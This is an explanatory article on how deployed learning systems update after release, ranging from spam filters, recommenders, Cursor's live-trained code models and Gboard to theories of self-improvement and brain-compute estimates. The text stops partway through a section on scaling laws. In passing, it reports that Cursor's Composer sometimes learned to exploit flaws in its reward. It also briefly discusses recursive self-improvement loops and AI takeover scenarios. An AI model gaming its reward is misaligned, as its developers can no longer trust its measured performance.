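# Limits on generality and self-improvement in deployed learning systems, and the role of compute

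## What it means for a deployed system to learn

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. For most machine learning products, a company trains the program on a large body of data, releases it, and keeps the results of the training fixed while people use it. If a thousand users correct a chatbot's mistake on Monday, the network behind the chatbot is normally the same on Tuesday. Some products, such as spam filters and recommendation feeds, keep learning during use, but nearly always within a single task.

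Do software methods exist that would let a deployed system improve itself across many tasks? How much does hardware limit such generality, as opposed to ideas, data or feedback? People who argue about these questions often mean different things by "learning", "self-improvement" and "compute".

### Weights, training and inference in a spam filter

Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. In a neural network, they set the strength of the connections between nodes. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. A spam filter can work with about a million, and its whole mechanism can be described on one page.

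Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, printed the full code of such a filter. They used it on web pages, but the design came from e-mail filtering and works the same way there. The program cuts a text into overlapping runs of four characters, so that "free pills" gives "free", "ree ", "ee p" and so on. Each run points to one of the million weights, all of which start at zero. To judge a text, the program adds up the weights of the different runs in it and turns the sum into a probability:

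p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

When somebody labels the text, the program changes each weight it has just used:

new weight = old weight + 0.002 × (label − p)

The label is 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. Suppose a message contains 500 different runs whose weights add up to zero, so the filter estimates a 0.5 probability of spam. When the user marks the message as spam, each of the 500 weights rises by 0.002 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.001. The message's weights now add up to 0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.62. Another message that was also at 0.5 and shares 200 of those runs moves to about 0.55, although nobody has labelled it. If the filter had already put the first message at 0.99, marking it as spam would have raised each weight by only 0.00002.

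Changing the weights is training. Computing the score with the weights held fixed is inference, and deployment is the step of putting a system into service for its users. Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, meaning single additions, multiplications and the like. Scoring the message above takes about 500 FLOP, and correcting the weights takes roughly as many again. (The similar-looking FLOP/s gives the speed of a chip, in operations per second.)

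Cormack and his co-authors trained their filter before using it and then kept its weights fixed. One version learned from only 756 labelled pages, then scored about 500 million pages in some 48 hours on an ordinary PC. Pathak, Sharifi and Raj (2011) explained in *Privacy-Preserving Spam Filtering* that a practical email filter has to learn from a stream of new messages, because users are unlikely to go back and relabel old mail. This is online learning, in which the update rule runs on each small block of messages as it comes in, whereas batch learning goes over a complete dataset repeatedly until the weights settle. The junk filter in the mail program Thunderbird also adapts to what its user marks, according to Mozilla's *Thunderbird and Junk / Spam Messages*, though it uses a different formula. A filter this simple can therefore learn in service without new mathematics, as long as somebody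 keeps running the update rule after release.

It also matters whether a click changes the weights used for everyone, for one user, or both. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009) describes a spam filter that combined one set of weights shared by everyone with a separate set for each of 400,000 mail users. Users who had labelled a lot of mail saw up to 65% less spam. Users who had labelled none saw almost 20% less, because the separate sets absorbed individual quirks that would otherwise have affected the shared weights.

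### Four things that go by the name of learning

Suppose an employee tells an AI assistant on Monday that the firm's invoices must carry a purchase order number. A week later, the assistant drafts an invoice and includes the number. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The correction may have changed the weights, as the click did in the spam filter. Such a training step can alter the whole network or only an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model.

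Or the assistant's software may have saved a note. The next time invoices come up, the software finds the note and gives it to the model with the request, and the weights don't change. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this arrangement on models with frozen weights, using a memory that reduces each episode to rules in plain language. Success rates rose as the memory filled up, but stayed flat for the same models without it. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, two models from different companies, also each did better than their own baselines when they read the notes the other had built up. Weight changes can't be moved between two different networks this way, so what was learned must have been in the text. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem all work for a firm called The Memory Company and have an interest in the result, but they released their data and test software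 for others to check.

A third possibility is that the employee never closed the conversation. A language model processes everything in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, so an earlier instruction affects later output. The effect ends when the conversation ends or the instruction drops out of the window.

Finally, the developer may have replaced the model with a newly trained version over the weekend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists monitoring and updates as the last stage of AI development. At this stage, developers collect feedback, fine-tune the previous version (train it a little further) on new material, and connect it to databases of recent facts. That material may or may not have included the employee's correction. Users see an improved product under the same name, but the copy that the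 employee corrected did not change.

Writers disagree about which of these count as learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in an online AI publication, reserves the word for changes to weights and treats stored memory as a workaround, like the clues that a man with no memory tattoos on himself. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter piece, applies the word to any deployed system that turns its own experience into a lasting improvement, checks that nothing else has broken, and carries the improvement forward. It counts more than 20 start-ups built around some version of that loop, and predicts that memory and revised instructions will spread well before routine weight updates because they are cheaper and easier to inspect and undo. The claim "AI systems cannot learn after release" can therefore be true of a product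 under the first definition and false of the same product under the second.

The boundaries between the categories are also blurry, because what changes doesn't determine how long the change lasts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating one mid-sized language model. One method adjusts the weights for each input and resets them before the next, so its weight changes last no longer than information given in a conversation.

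The same experiment shows that a system can lose what it has learned without any change to its weights. Continual learning means learning new things over time while keeping the old, and the usual worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the weights that held earlier abilities. Changing only notes or instructions might seem safe because it leaves the weights alone. In the experiment, the model learned three unrelated tasks in sequence. With a method that only rewrites the model's instructions, it quickly gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain once it moved on to biology. With a method that retrains the weights while holding the model close to its own earlier answers, it finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. The experiment used one model and 500 training examples per task, so it does not rank the methods in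 general.

### Generality

Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do, or can learn to do, without anyone redesigning it. In practice, the range of tasks a system can do doesn't show whether it is still learning. A chatbot with fixed weights translates, writes code and explains tax forms, while a spam filter can learn every day and still only estimate whether a message is spam.

Generality also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. It classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to related tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein. A system can evidently be general-purpose in this sense even if it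 has no use outside molecular biology.

A learning method can be far more general than the system that uses it. Pathak and colleagues point out that their procedure would work for any yes-or-no classification, such as predicting the likelihood of a disease from medical records. But a deployed spam filter would not learn to do this unless a person chose the task, supplied the records and said which answers were right.

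### Three grades of self-improvement

The lowest grade is better parameters within a fixed method. Write θ for what a system has learned so far, E for its new experience and U for its update rule. Then

θ(next) = U(θ, E)

and U never changes. In the spam filter, θ is the million weights and U is the formula with 0.002 in it. The filter improves, but the way it improves is the same on the thousandth day as on the first.

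At the next grade the learning method itself gets better:

U(next) = Γ(U, E)

Here Γ is a procedure that revises the update rule based on experience. A filter would reach this grade if it tried step sizes of 0.001 and 0.004 on last month's mail and kept whichever caught more spam. Cormack and colleagues chose their filter's step size themselves, settling on 0.002 from earlier work with e-mail.

The highest grade is improvement that compounds, where each better method makes the next improvement easier to find. This requires a system whose skills include improving learning systems. The spam filter can't improve this way, because catching more spam doesn't help it design learning rules.

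Sources differ on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Two surveys, *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), apply the term once a system revises its own updater. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, set a stricter requirement: the system must keep getting better at improving itself, without diminishing returns. He classed "learning to learn" methods as only weak self-improvement. In one of his examples, a program that makes other programs faster is run on its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program has improved itself, but by only about 24% in total, whereas ten passes at a steady 20% would have made it about six times as fast.

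*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) places virtually all current language models and agents at the weak level of Yampolskiy's scale and judges that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. That judgment concerns individual systems, but a self-improvement loop can extend beyond one system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers could together form a process in which each cycle's gains feed the next, without any single program rewriting itself. More AI involvement in research is not enough to establish such a process, because the gains must carry over from one cycle to the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak loops that still include people as arguably already operating, and leaves open whether they would stall for lack of good enough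 feedback or need rapidly growing resources to continue.

Two notes in the same text file can belong to different grades of learning. A note that invoices need an order number is learning within a fixed method, while a note on how to write more useful notes changes the method. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* is therefore right to reject matching the grades to the parts of the system that change, with notes at the bottom and code at the top. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes updates by whether they affect behaviour in the present episode, behaviour in later use, or the procedures that produce and approve future updates.

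### Three meanings of "limited by compute"

Almost any program runs better with more memory or a faster processor, but Yampolskiy did not count this as recursive improvement, because the program has become no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to design a faster kind of memory rather than receive more of the kind it has. Hardware may still determine what a system can do and what its makers can find out, and it can do so in three places.

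One kind of compute is the hardware that runs the product. A phone or a server has to hold the weights and do the arithmetic fast enough for the user, and if the product learns while in use, the updates need compute too. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have made this kind of compute more important. It hardly matters for the spam filter, because a faster computer would only sort the mail sooner.

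Compute can also mean the computation used to train the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest stage of training a leading general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The claim that AI is limited by compute in this sense means that a larger training run would produce a more capable or more general system, even without new ideas.

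Experimental compute is used to test research ideas. Suppose a team has ten candidate update rules and ten ways of splitting up text. Trying every combination takes 100 training runs, though the product will use only one of the combinations. Each run takes little compute for a spam filter but can take a great deal for a large language model, and a test on a small network may mislead the team about a large one. A shortage of experimental compute slows the discovery of better methods, including methods for learning during deployment, however much hardware the finished product might need.

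Much of the disagreement about hardware comes from confusing the compute needed to train a model, to run it, and to do experiments. Showing that a capable model runs on a laptop answers a claim about running it, but not one about training it. Similarly, the price of a giant training run doesn't show how many good ideas are waiting to be tested. The same chips can often do all three kinds of work, so a company that uses more of them to answer users has fewer left for experiments. The emphasis has also shifted over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that advances came largely from bigger training runs for most of the past decade, but that since January 2025 more of them have come from refinements after the main training stage and from extra compute at the time of use.

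## Which deployed systems learn, and what changes in them

Recommendation and advertising systems are the clearest example of products that keep training while people use them. They choose which video, song or advertisement to show next, and their predictions go out of date quickly because tastes and the available items keep changing. Companies generally train these models on stored data first and then on a continuous stream of new interactions, according to *Rec-Distill* (2026), which describes one such pipeline. Other products change more slowly in response to use. Some code assistants get new weights within hours, phone keyboards take weeks, and most chat assistants go months between versions.

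### From a click to new weights

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind a recommendation service that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sells to other businesses. The paper is four years old, but it documents every step. It justifies continuous training on the grounds that a user's interests can change from one minute to the next, whereas the patterns in language and images hardly change over centuries.

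A Monolith model has two sorts of weights, embeddings and the weights of a neural network. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user, video or advertisement. The network combines embeddings to estimate, for example, the chance of a click. The model usually takes up several terabytes, most of it embeddings. The system creates an embedding for a new video once the video has appeared often enough, and it deletes embeddings that have been inactive for a set time. The number of weights therefore changes along with their values.

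When a user clicks on an advertisement, the click goes into one log and a description of the user, the advertisement and the situation goes into another. The two records may arrive in either order, and a user may buy a product days after seeing it. A program called a joiner matches the records using a key unique to each request, and each matched pair is a training example. The joiner moves descriptions that have waited too long for a match from memory to disk.

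People ignore far more advertisements than they click on, so the system keeps only a sample of the ignored ones. This makes clicks look more common than they are, and the system has to correct its estimates when it serves them. If it kept one ignored advertisement in ten, the estimated odds of a click would be ten times too high. The correction would change a raw estimate of 0.5 (odds of one to one) to about 0.09 (odds of one to ten).

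A training machine reads the example, fetches the relevant weights, calculates the correction and writes the new values to a training copy of the model. Users get their predictions from a separate serving copy. Sending the whole model, which is several terabytes, would take too long, so the system tracks which embeddings have changed since the last transfer and sends only those, about once a minute. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the transfer is roughly 400 megabytes. The weights of the neural network change much more slowly, so the system transfers them once a day, when traffic is lowest. A click can therefore change a user's own embedding in the serving copy within minutes, while the network that combines the embeddings stays the same there until the daily transfer.

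Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of updating with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing scores 50%. They first took seven days of public advertising data, trained the model on five days, and replayed the other two as if they were live. Without updates, the model scored about 79.4%. Updating it every five hours gave 79.66%, every hour 79.78%, and every half hour 79.80%. Updating every five hours produced most of the gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added very little.

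In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, however, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. The paper doesn't explain why this gain is so much larger or say how old the batch-trained model was. An old comparison model would make online training look better, so the live figure is weak evidence for updating every minute rather than every few hours.

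The system also tolerated losing some of what it had learned. ByteDance backs up the training copy only once a day. In the paper's example, 1,000 machines each hold part of the weights for 15 million daily users, and one machine fails every ten days, losing a day's feedback from about 15,000 people. The engineers had expected to need more frequent backups but saw almost no loss of quality with daily ones.

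All of this learning happens within a design that people have fixed. Engineers choose which actions count as success, what information describes a request and the network's layout. When they change the layout, they retrain the model on historical data before returning it to live data.

### A music service that retrains every ten minutes

The more recent *Sona Technical Report* (2026), from the Russian streaming service Yandex Music, describes SONA, a model that picks tracks on smart speakers when a listener presses play without naming an artist or a mood. It learns from plays, skips, likes and dislikes.

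When a listener skips a track, SONA adds the skip to a record of the listener's recent events, which the model uses as input the next time it picks tracks. This changes the recommendations without changing any weights, much as an earlier message affects a chatbot's later replies. The skip also becomes training data. The system groups events into sessions over at least 15 minutes, removes bot traffic, and reconstructs the listening history that the model had when it chose the track, so that the training example matches the input used for that choice.

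SONA's trainer adjusts the weights, and a new version of the model goes into service every ten minutes. Half of all events affect the weights in service within 45 minutes, and 99% within an hour. SONA updates the encoder that reads the listening history on the same schedule as the parts that propose and rank tracks, while Monolith updates its embeddings every minute and its network every day.

Other parts change more slowly or stay fixed. SONA learns to rank tracks partly by imitating a larger "teacher" model, which Yandex refreshes daily. It identifies each track by three codes that a separate program assigned in advance and that stay fixed during training and service.

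In a live comparison, SONA replaced a system that used more than 15 separate programs to propose tracks and further models to rank them. Active users rose by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. These gains came from the whole new design, and the test did not measure the effect of continuous training separately.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains advertising models in a similar way. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a model with 160 million weights that serves over 400 million users and receives updated weights in real time. A separate reward system provides part of the training signal by estimating what other choices of advertisement would have been worth, because users react only to the advertisements they see and showing them experimental ones can hurt results. *TAGR* (2026), which covers Kuaishou's live-stream advertising,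 also describes streaming data, estimated rewards and regular transfers of updated weights to the serving machines.

### Spam, fraud and factory inspection

A personal spam filter can learn even faster than a recommender, because it gets the correct label as soon as its owner clicks "junk". Fraud detection uses similar methods, but its labels often arrive late. A bank may discover that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it days or weeks later. If the bank blocks the payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine. Running the update rule more often would not help much in either case, because the bank does not have the label.

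Makers of industrial software have also started to offer ways to update models after deployment. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec Software, which sells image-recognition tools for factories, introduced a continual-learning feature in 2026 for adapting models to changes on the production line.

### Code assistants that learn from acceptance and rejection

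Cursor, which makes a code editor, has applied live training to language models. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

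Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing in the second case. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the edit and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

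To turn rewards into weight changes, Cursor uses a policy gradient. In simplified form, the rule is

change in θ ∝ average of [ R × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ is the weights, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The update moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

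The formula holds only if the average covers actions by the current version of the model. After each update, the existing data comes from an outdated version. Cursor therefore has to release the new weights and collect fresh data on how users react before the next update. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so a two-hour cycle could draw on about 33 million of them.

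The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model improved mostly by learning when to show nothing. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, accepted suggestions would have stayed at about 30 for every 100 the old model showed, while rejected ones would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

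Cursor later extended live training to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

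In live comparisons, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the model sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the reward. But Composer is a large language model that handles many kinds of programming work, and it can receive new weights several times a day based on how people use it, so at least one deployed language model does learn from use.

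Cursor's system is still far from an assistant that learns from its owner. Because the rewards are noisy, Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress, and a single programmer's correction has little effect. Everyone using the same version gets the same weights. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions adapted to particular organisations.

Cursor also uses feedback in a slower way. In AI Engineer's talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), the Cursor engineer Lee Robinson explained that the company uses ratings, comments and comparisons between versions to find where a model is weak. Staff then create tests and practice tasks for the next model. One method is to delete a feature from a working application and reward the model for rebuilding it so that all the tests pass. The weights change in a later training run, when the next model practises these tasks.

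Developers can use raw usage records directly in such a training run. Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI in 2026, learned partly from trillions of tokens of interactions between Cursor users, their code and their software tools. GitHub has likewise improved its edit-suggestion model through a series of major updates since launch. Code assistants in general thus do not depend on frequent training on users' live reactions, a method one company has chosen for some of its models.

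### Phone keyboards

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, learns from what people type, but the language model on the phone does not change with every sentence. Google trains it by federated learning, which trains one shared model on data from many devices while limiting who can see the data. In the original version, a server sent the current model to a group of phones. Each phone calculated how the weights should change to better predict its owner's text and sent back only that change. The server combined the changes and started another round. Companies have used the same approach to train fraud detectors on records held by several banks.

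Google adds random noise during training to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every Gboard language model in service that has trained on user data now has this protection. The protection also limits what the model can learn. A phrase that thousands of people type can influence the weights, but a phrase that only one person types should have almost no effect. Monolith, by contrast, learns about individuals by giving each user a separate embedding.

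The original method was slow because phones took part only when they had a charged battery, a power supply and a Wi-Fi connection. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese model that took 38 days to train. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed, while 6.5 million received a task but failed to finish it and 20.5 million never received one. Doing the calculations on phones also limited the size of the models.

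Google's new system trains the model on its servers. Phones upload encrypted typing data, which stayed on the phone in the earlier version. Only specially protected server hardware can decrypt the data, using programs that Google has published for outsiders to inspect. For the Japanese model, the system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Google still calls the method federated learning, a term it redefined in 2024 to refer to privacy principles instead of where the calculation takes place.

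With the new system, Google trained an English model in three weeks, compared with two months for the model it was meant to replace. The new model's privacy limit was three times as strict, but in a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate at which users altered Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same. The models are tiny by current standards, with at most 10 million weights so far.

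Data from real use seems to matter for quality. According to Xu and Zhang, adapting small models to users' typing has improved key measures by 3% to 13%. They also found that, before any training on user data, models first trained on phone conversations written by a large language model had 22.8% higher next-word accuracy than models first trained on ordinary web text. After training on user data, only a slight advantage remained.

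### Robots and cars

A robot can learn from its own attempts, but a single robot gathers experience slowly, so researchers have begun to train one policy for a whole fleet. A policy is the model that chooses actions. Here, it turns camera images and instructions into movements.

*Learning While Deploying* (2026) starts with a policy that has already learned a broad range of tasks from stored data. Robots run this policy in the real world, and their successes, failures, and human interventions are used to train it further with reinforcement learning. The robots share the improved policy, so one robot can benefit from another's mistakes. The goal is to improve the policy without narrowing the range of tasks it can perform, and the paper describes finding a scalable way to do this as an open problem.

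*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) updates a shared policy during deployment without experts demonstrating the right movements. The experiments used up to 96 robots, with the same collection time per robot at every fleet size. One hour from each of 96 robots provides four days of experience. The number of robots therefore limits learning, as the amount of compute does, because a faster chip speeds up a calculation but not a physical attempt. Both projects are research on real robots and do not show that robots on general sale learn this way.

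Driver-assistance systems usually take longer to go from collecting data to updating the network. At Tesla, for example, cars upload selected recordings from the road, and the company uses them to train a new network on its own computers. Engineers test the network before sending it to the cars as a software update. Until that update arrives, a car's network stays the same, even if the car meets the same confusing junction every morning.

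### Chat assistants and memory

Most chat assistants follow the same pattern as the cars. Jackson and colleagues write in their post on Tab that, unlike Cursor, most providers of language models train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and release a new named model every few months. Between releases, these assistants can appear to learn about a user because memory features store text outside the model.

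These features work the same way as the saved note about purchase order numbers. For example, if a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the assistant can use a saved note of this to suggest suitable restaurants when she asks in June where to take her parents for dinner.

If there are only a few notes, the software can include them all every time. A thousand notes of 20 words each would add 20,000 words to every question, so larger memories need a way to select. A common method converts the question and each note into embeddings, q and n, and compares their directions:

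similarity = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The software retrieves the notes with the highest scores. Some memory features also search old conversations or keep a running summary of them, but the selected text reaches the model in the same way.

Searching saved notes leads to different mistakes from training. If the search fails to connect "dinner" with "vegetarian", the assistant may suggest a steakhouse even though the note is still on file. Deleting the note removes the information from future conversations, as long as no other saved text repeats it, without anyone having to find and undo its effects among billions of weights.

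As of early December 2026, none of the leading developers appears to have released a general chat assistant whose weights change continuously in response to conversations. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a language model that edits its own weights, but in an experiment rather than in a product that learns from its users. In one test, the model has to repair a damaged copy of itself. Among the systems described here, Composer comes closest to a general assistant with live weight updates, but its training signal comes from programming.

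The table gives the systems roughly in order of how quickly use changes their weights, with stored memory last.

| System | What it learns from | What changes | Interval | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal spam filter | Owner's junk markings | The filter's weights | Can be immediate | Sorting mail |
| Monolith (2022) | Clicks, likes and purchases | Embeddings and network weights | About a minute for embeddings, a day for the network | Ranking items and advertisements |
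| SONA | Plays, skips, likes and dislikes | Weights of the served model | 10 minutes | Choosing music |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Model weights | 1.5 to 2 hours | Predicting code edits |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | All model weights | About 5 hours | Programming tasks |
| Gboard | Typed text from many users | Weights of small language models | Weeks of training per release | Predicting and correcting text |
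| Research robot fleets | Task outcomes, sometimes human interventions | Shared policy | During deployment | Several physical tasks |
| Driver assistance | Recordings uploaded by cars | Network in the next software update | Each release | Driving |
| Chat assistant with memory | Statements and past conversations | Stored text, with weights fixed | Within or between conversations | Many kinds of tasks |

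## The case that compute is the main limit

One explanation for why learning systems have stayed narrow is that computers were too slow for anything more general. On this view, researchers find the right software fairly soon after the hardware for it becomes affordable, and achieve little before then. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for it over several decades. The performance of AI "tends to improve at the same pace" as researchers get faster machines, wrote Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

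### Moravec's estimate from the retina

To forecast when machines would catch up, Moravec needed a figure for the brain's computing power. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

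1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina by that factor and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips that did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is a weak check because Moravec had no separate way to measure that fraction.

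The figure also changed with the method. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he got 10^12 in the 1970s by counting switching events in the brain, 10^13 in the 1980s by scaling up from the retina by neuron count, and 10^14 in the 1990s by scaling up by volume instead. If the price of computing halves every year, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error in the figure moves the forecast date by only about seven years.

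Moravec used the same reasoning to explain AI's slow start. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, and their programs still ran at about a million instructions per second. Moravec rated that as barely the power of an insect. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. In those years programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles long distances.

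Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields needed fast computers, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, where a faster machine might not help. Moravec replied that most human know-how is unconscious and would also take enormous computing power to reproduce. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more of it.

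Moravec made a toy model in which the price of computing halves each year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get brain-level hardware in year 20. If the same money buys supercomputers for ten researchers, they get it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Even in his version of the argument, hardware determines the earliest possible date, and people still have to find the program.

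Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought a lack of theory was holding AI back. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day.

### Running a system and training it

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith revisited the estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what they do. This suggested 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he gave it more weight than scaling up from the retina. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance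 that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

Moravec's figure of 10^14 falls within that range, but hardware of this speed did not bring human-level AI. Several supercomputers had passed his earlier figure of 10^13 by the early 2000s, though robotics researchers could not use them. By 2020 a single V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, could do 10^14 FLOP/s. Anyone who expected the right program to follow soon after machines could run it had to explain the delay.

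The usual reply is that training takes far more compute than running the finished system. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had partly foreseen this. He expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the training and pass the results on to many cheap machines.

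The gap is just as large for language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that a model uses about 2 FLOP per weight to process a token and about 6 per weight to train on one. Chinchilla, a language model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built to test their theory of training, has 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. This gives

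running: 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token

training: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

A chip with 10^14 FLOP/s could run Chinchilla at about 700 tokens a second, counting only arithmetic and ignoring whether the weights fit in its memory. Training Chinchilla on the same chip would take about 186 years. One of Moravec's factory computers, at 1,000 times the speed, would need 68 days.

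The reply explains why fast chips were not enough, but it makes the date much harder to predict. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page on his forecasts, cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that training a program to match the brain would take around 10^33 FLOP. That is more than a billion times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Chinchilla was well short of human ability, but it could answer questions in dozens of subjects, so a fairly general system needed far less compute than the comparison with the brain suggested.

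### What ten times more compute does

If training compute is the limit, more of it should produce better models in a predictable way. Researchers describe this relationship with a scaling law, a formula they fit to the results of many training runs. The formula usually predicts the loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token of a text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 13.5%.

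Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of transformers, the network design behind most large language models, fell smoothly as compute increased over a more than millionfold range. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. On kinds of text that were not in the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on text like the training data. This is some of the best evidence available for the view that compute is the main limit, because the models got better at many kinds of text without any redesign.

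Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the relationship as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of weights, and the third is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the training runs. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post, compares the number of weights to the width of a telescope and the amount of training to the exposure time, because increasing either brings out finer detail.

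The constants in the original paper were somewhat wrong, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted them again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

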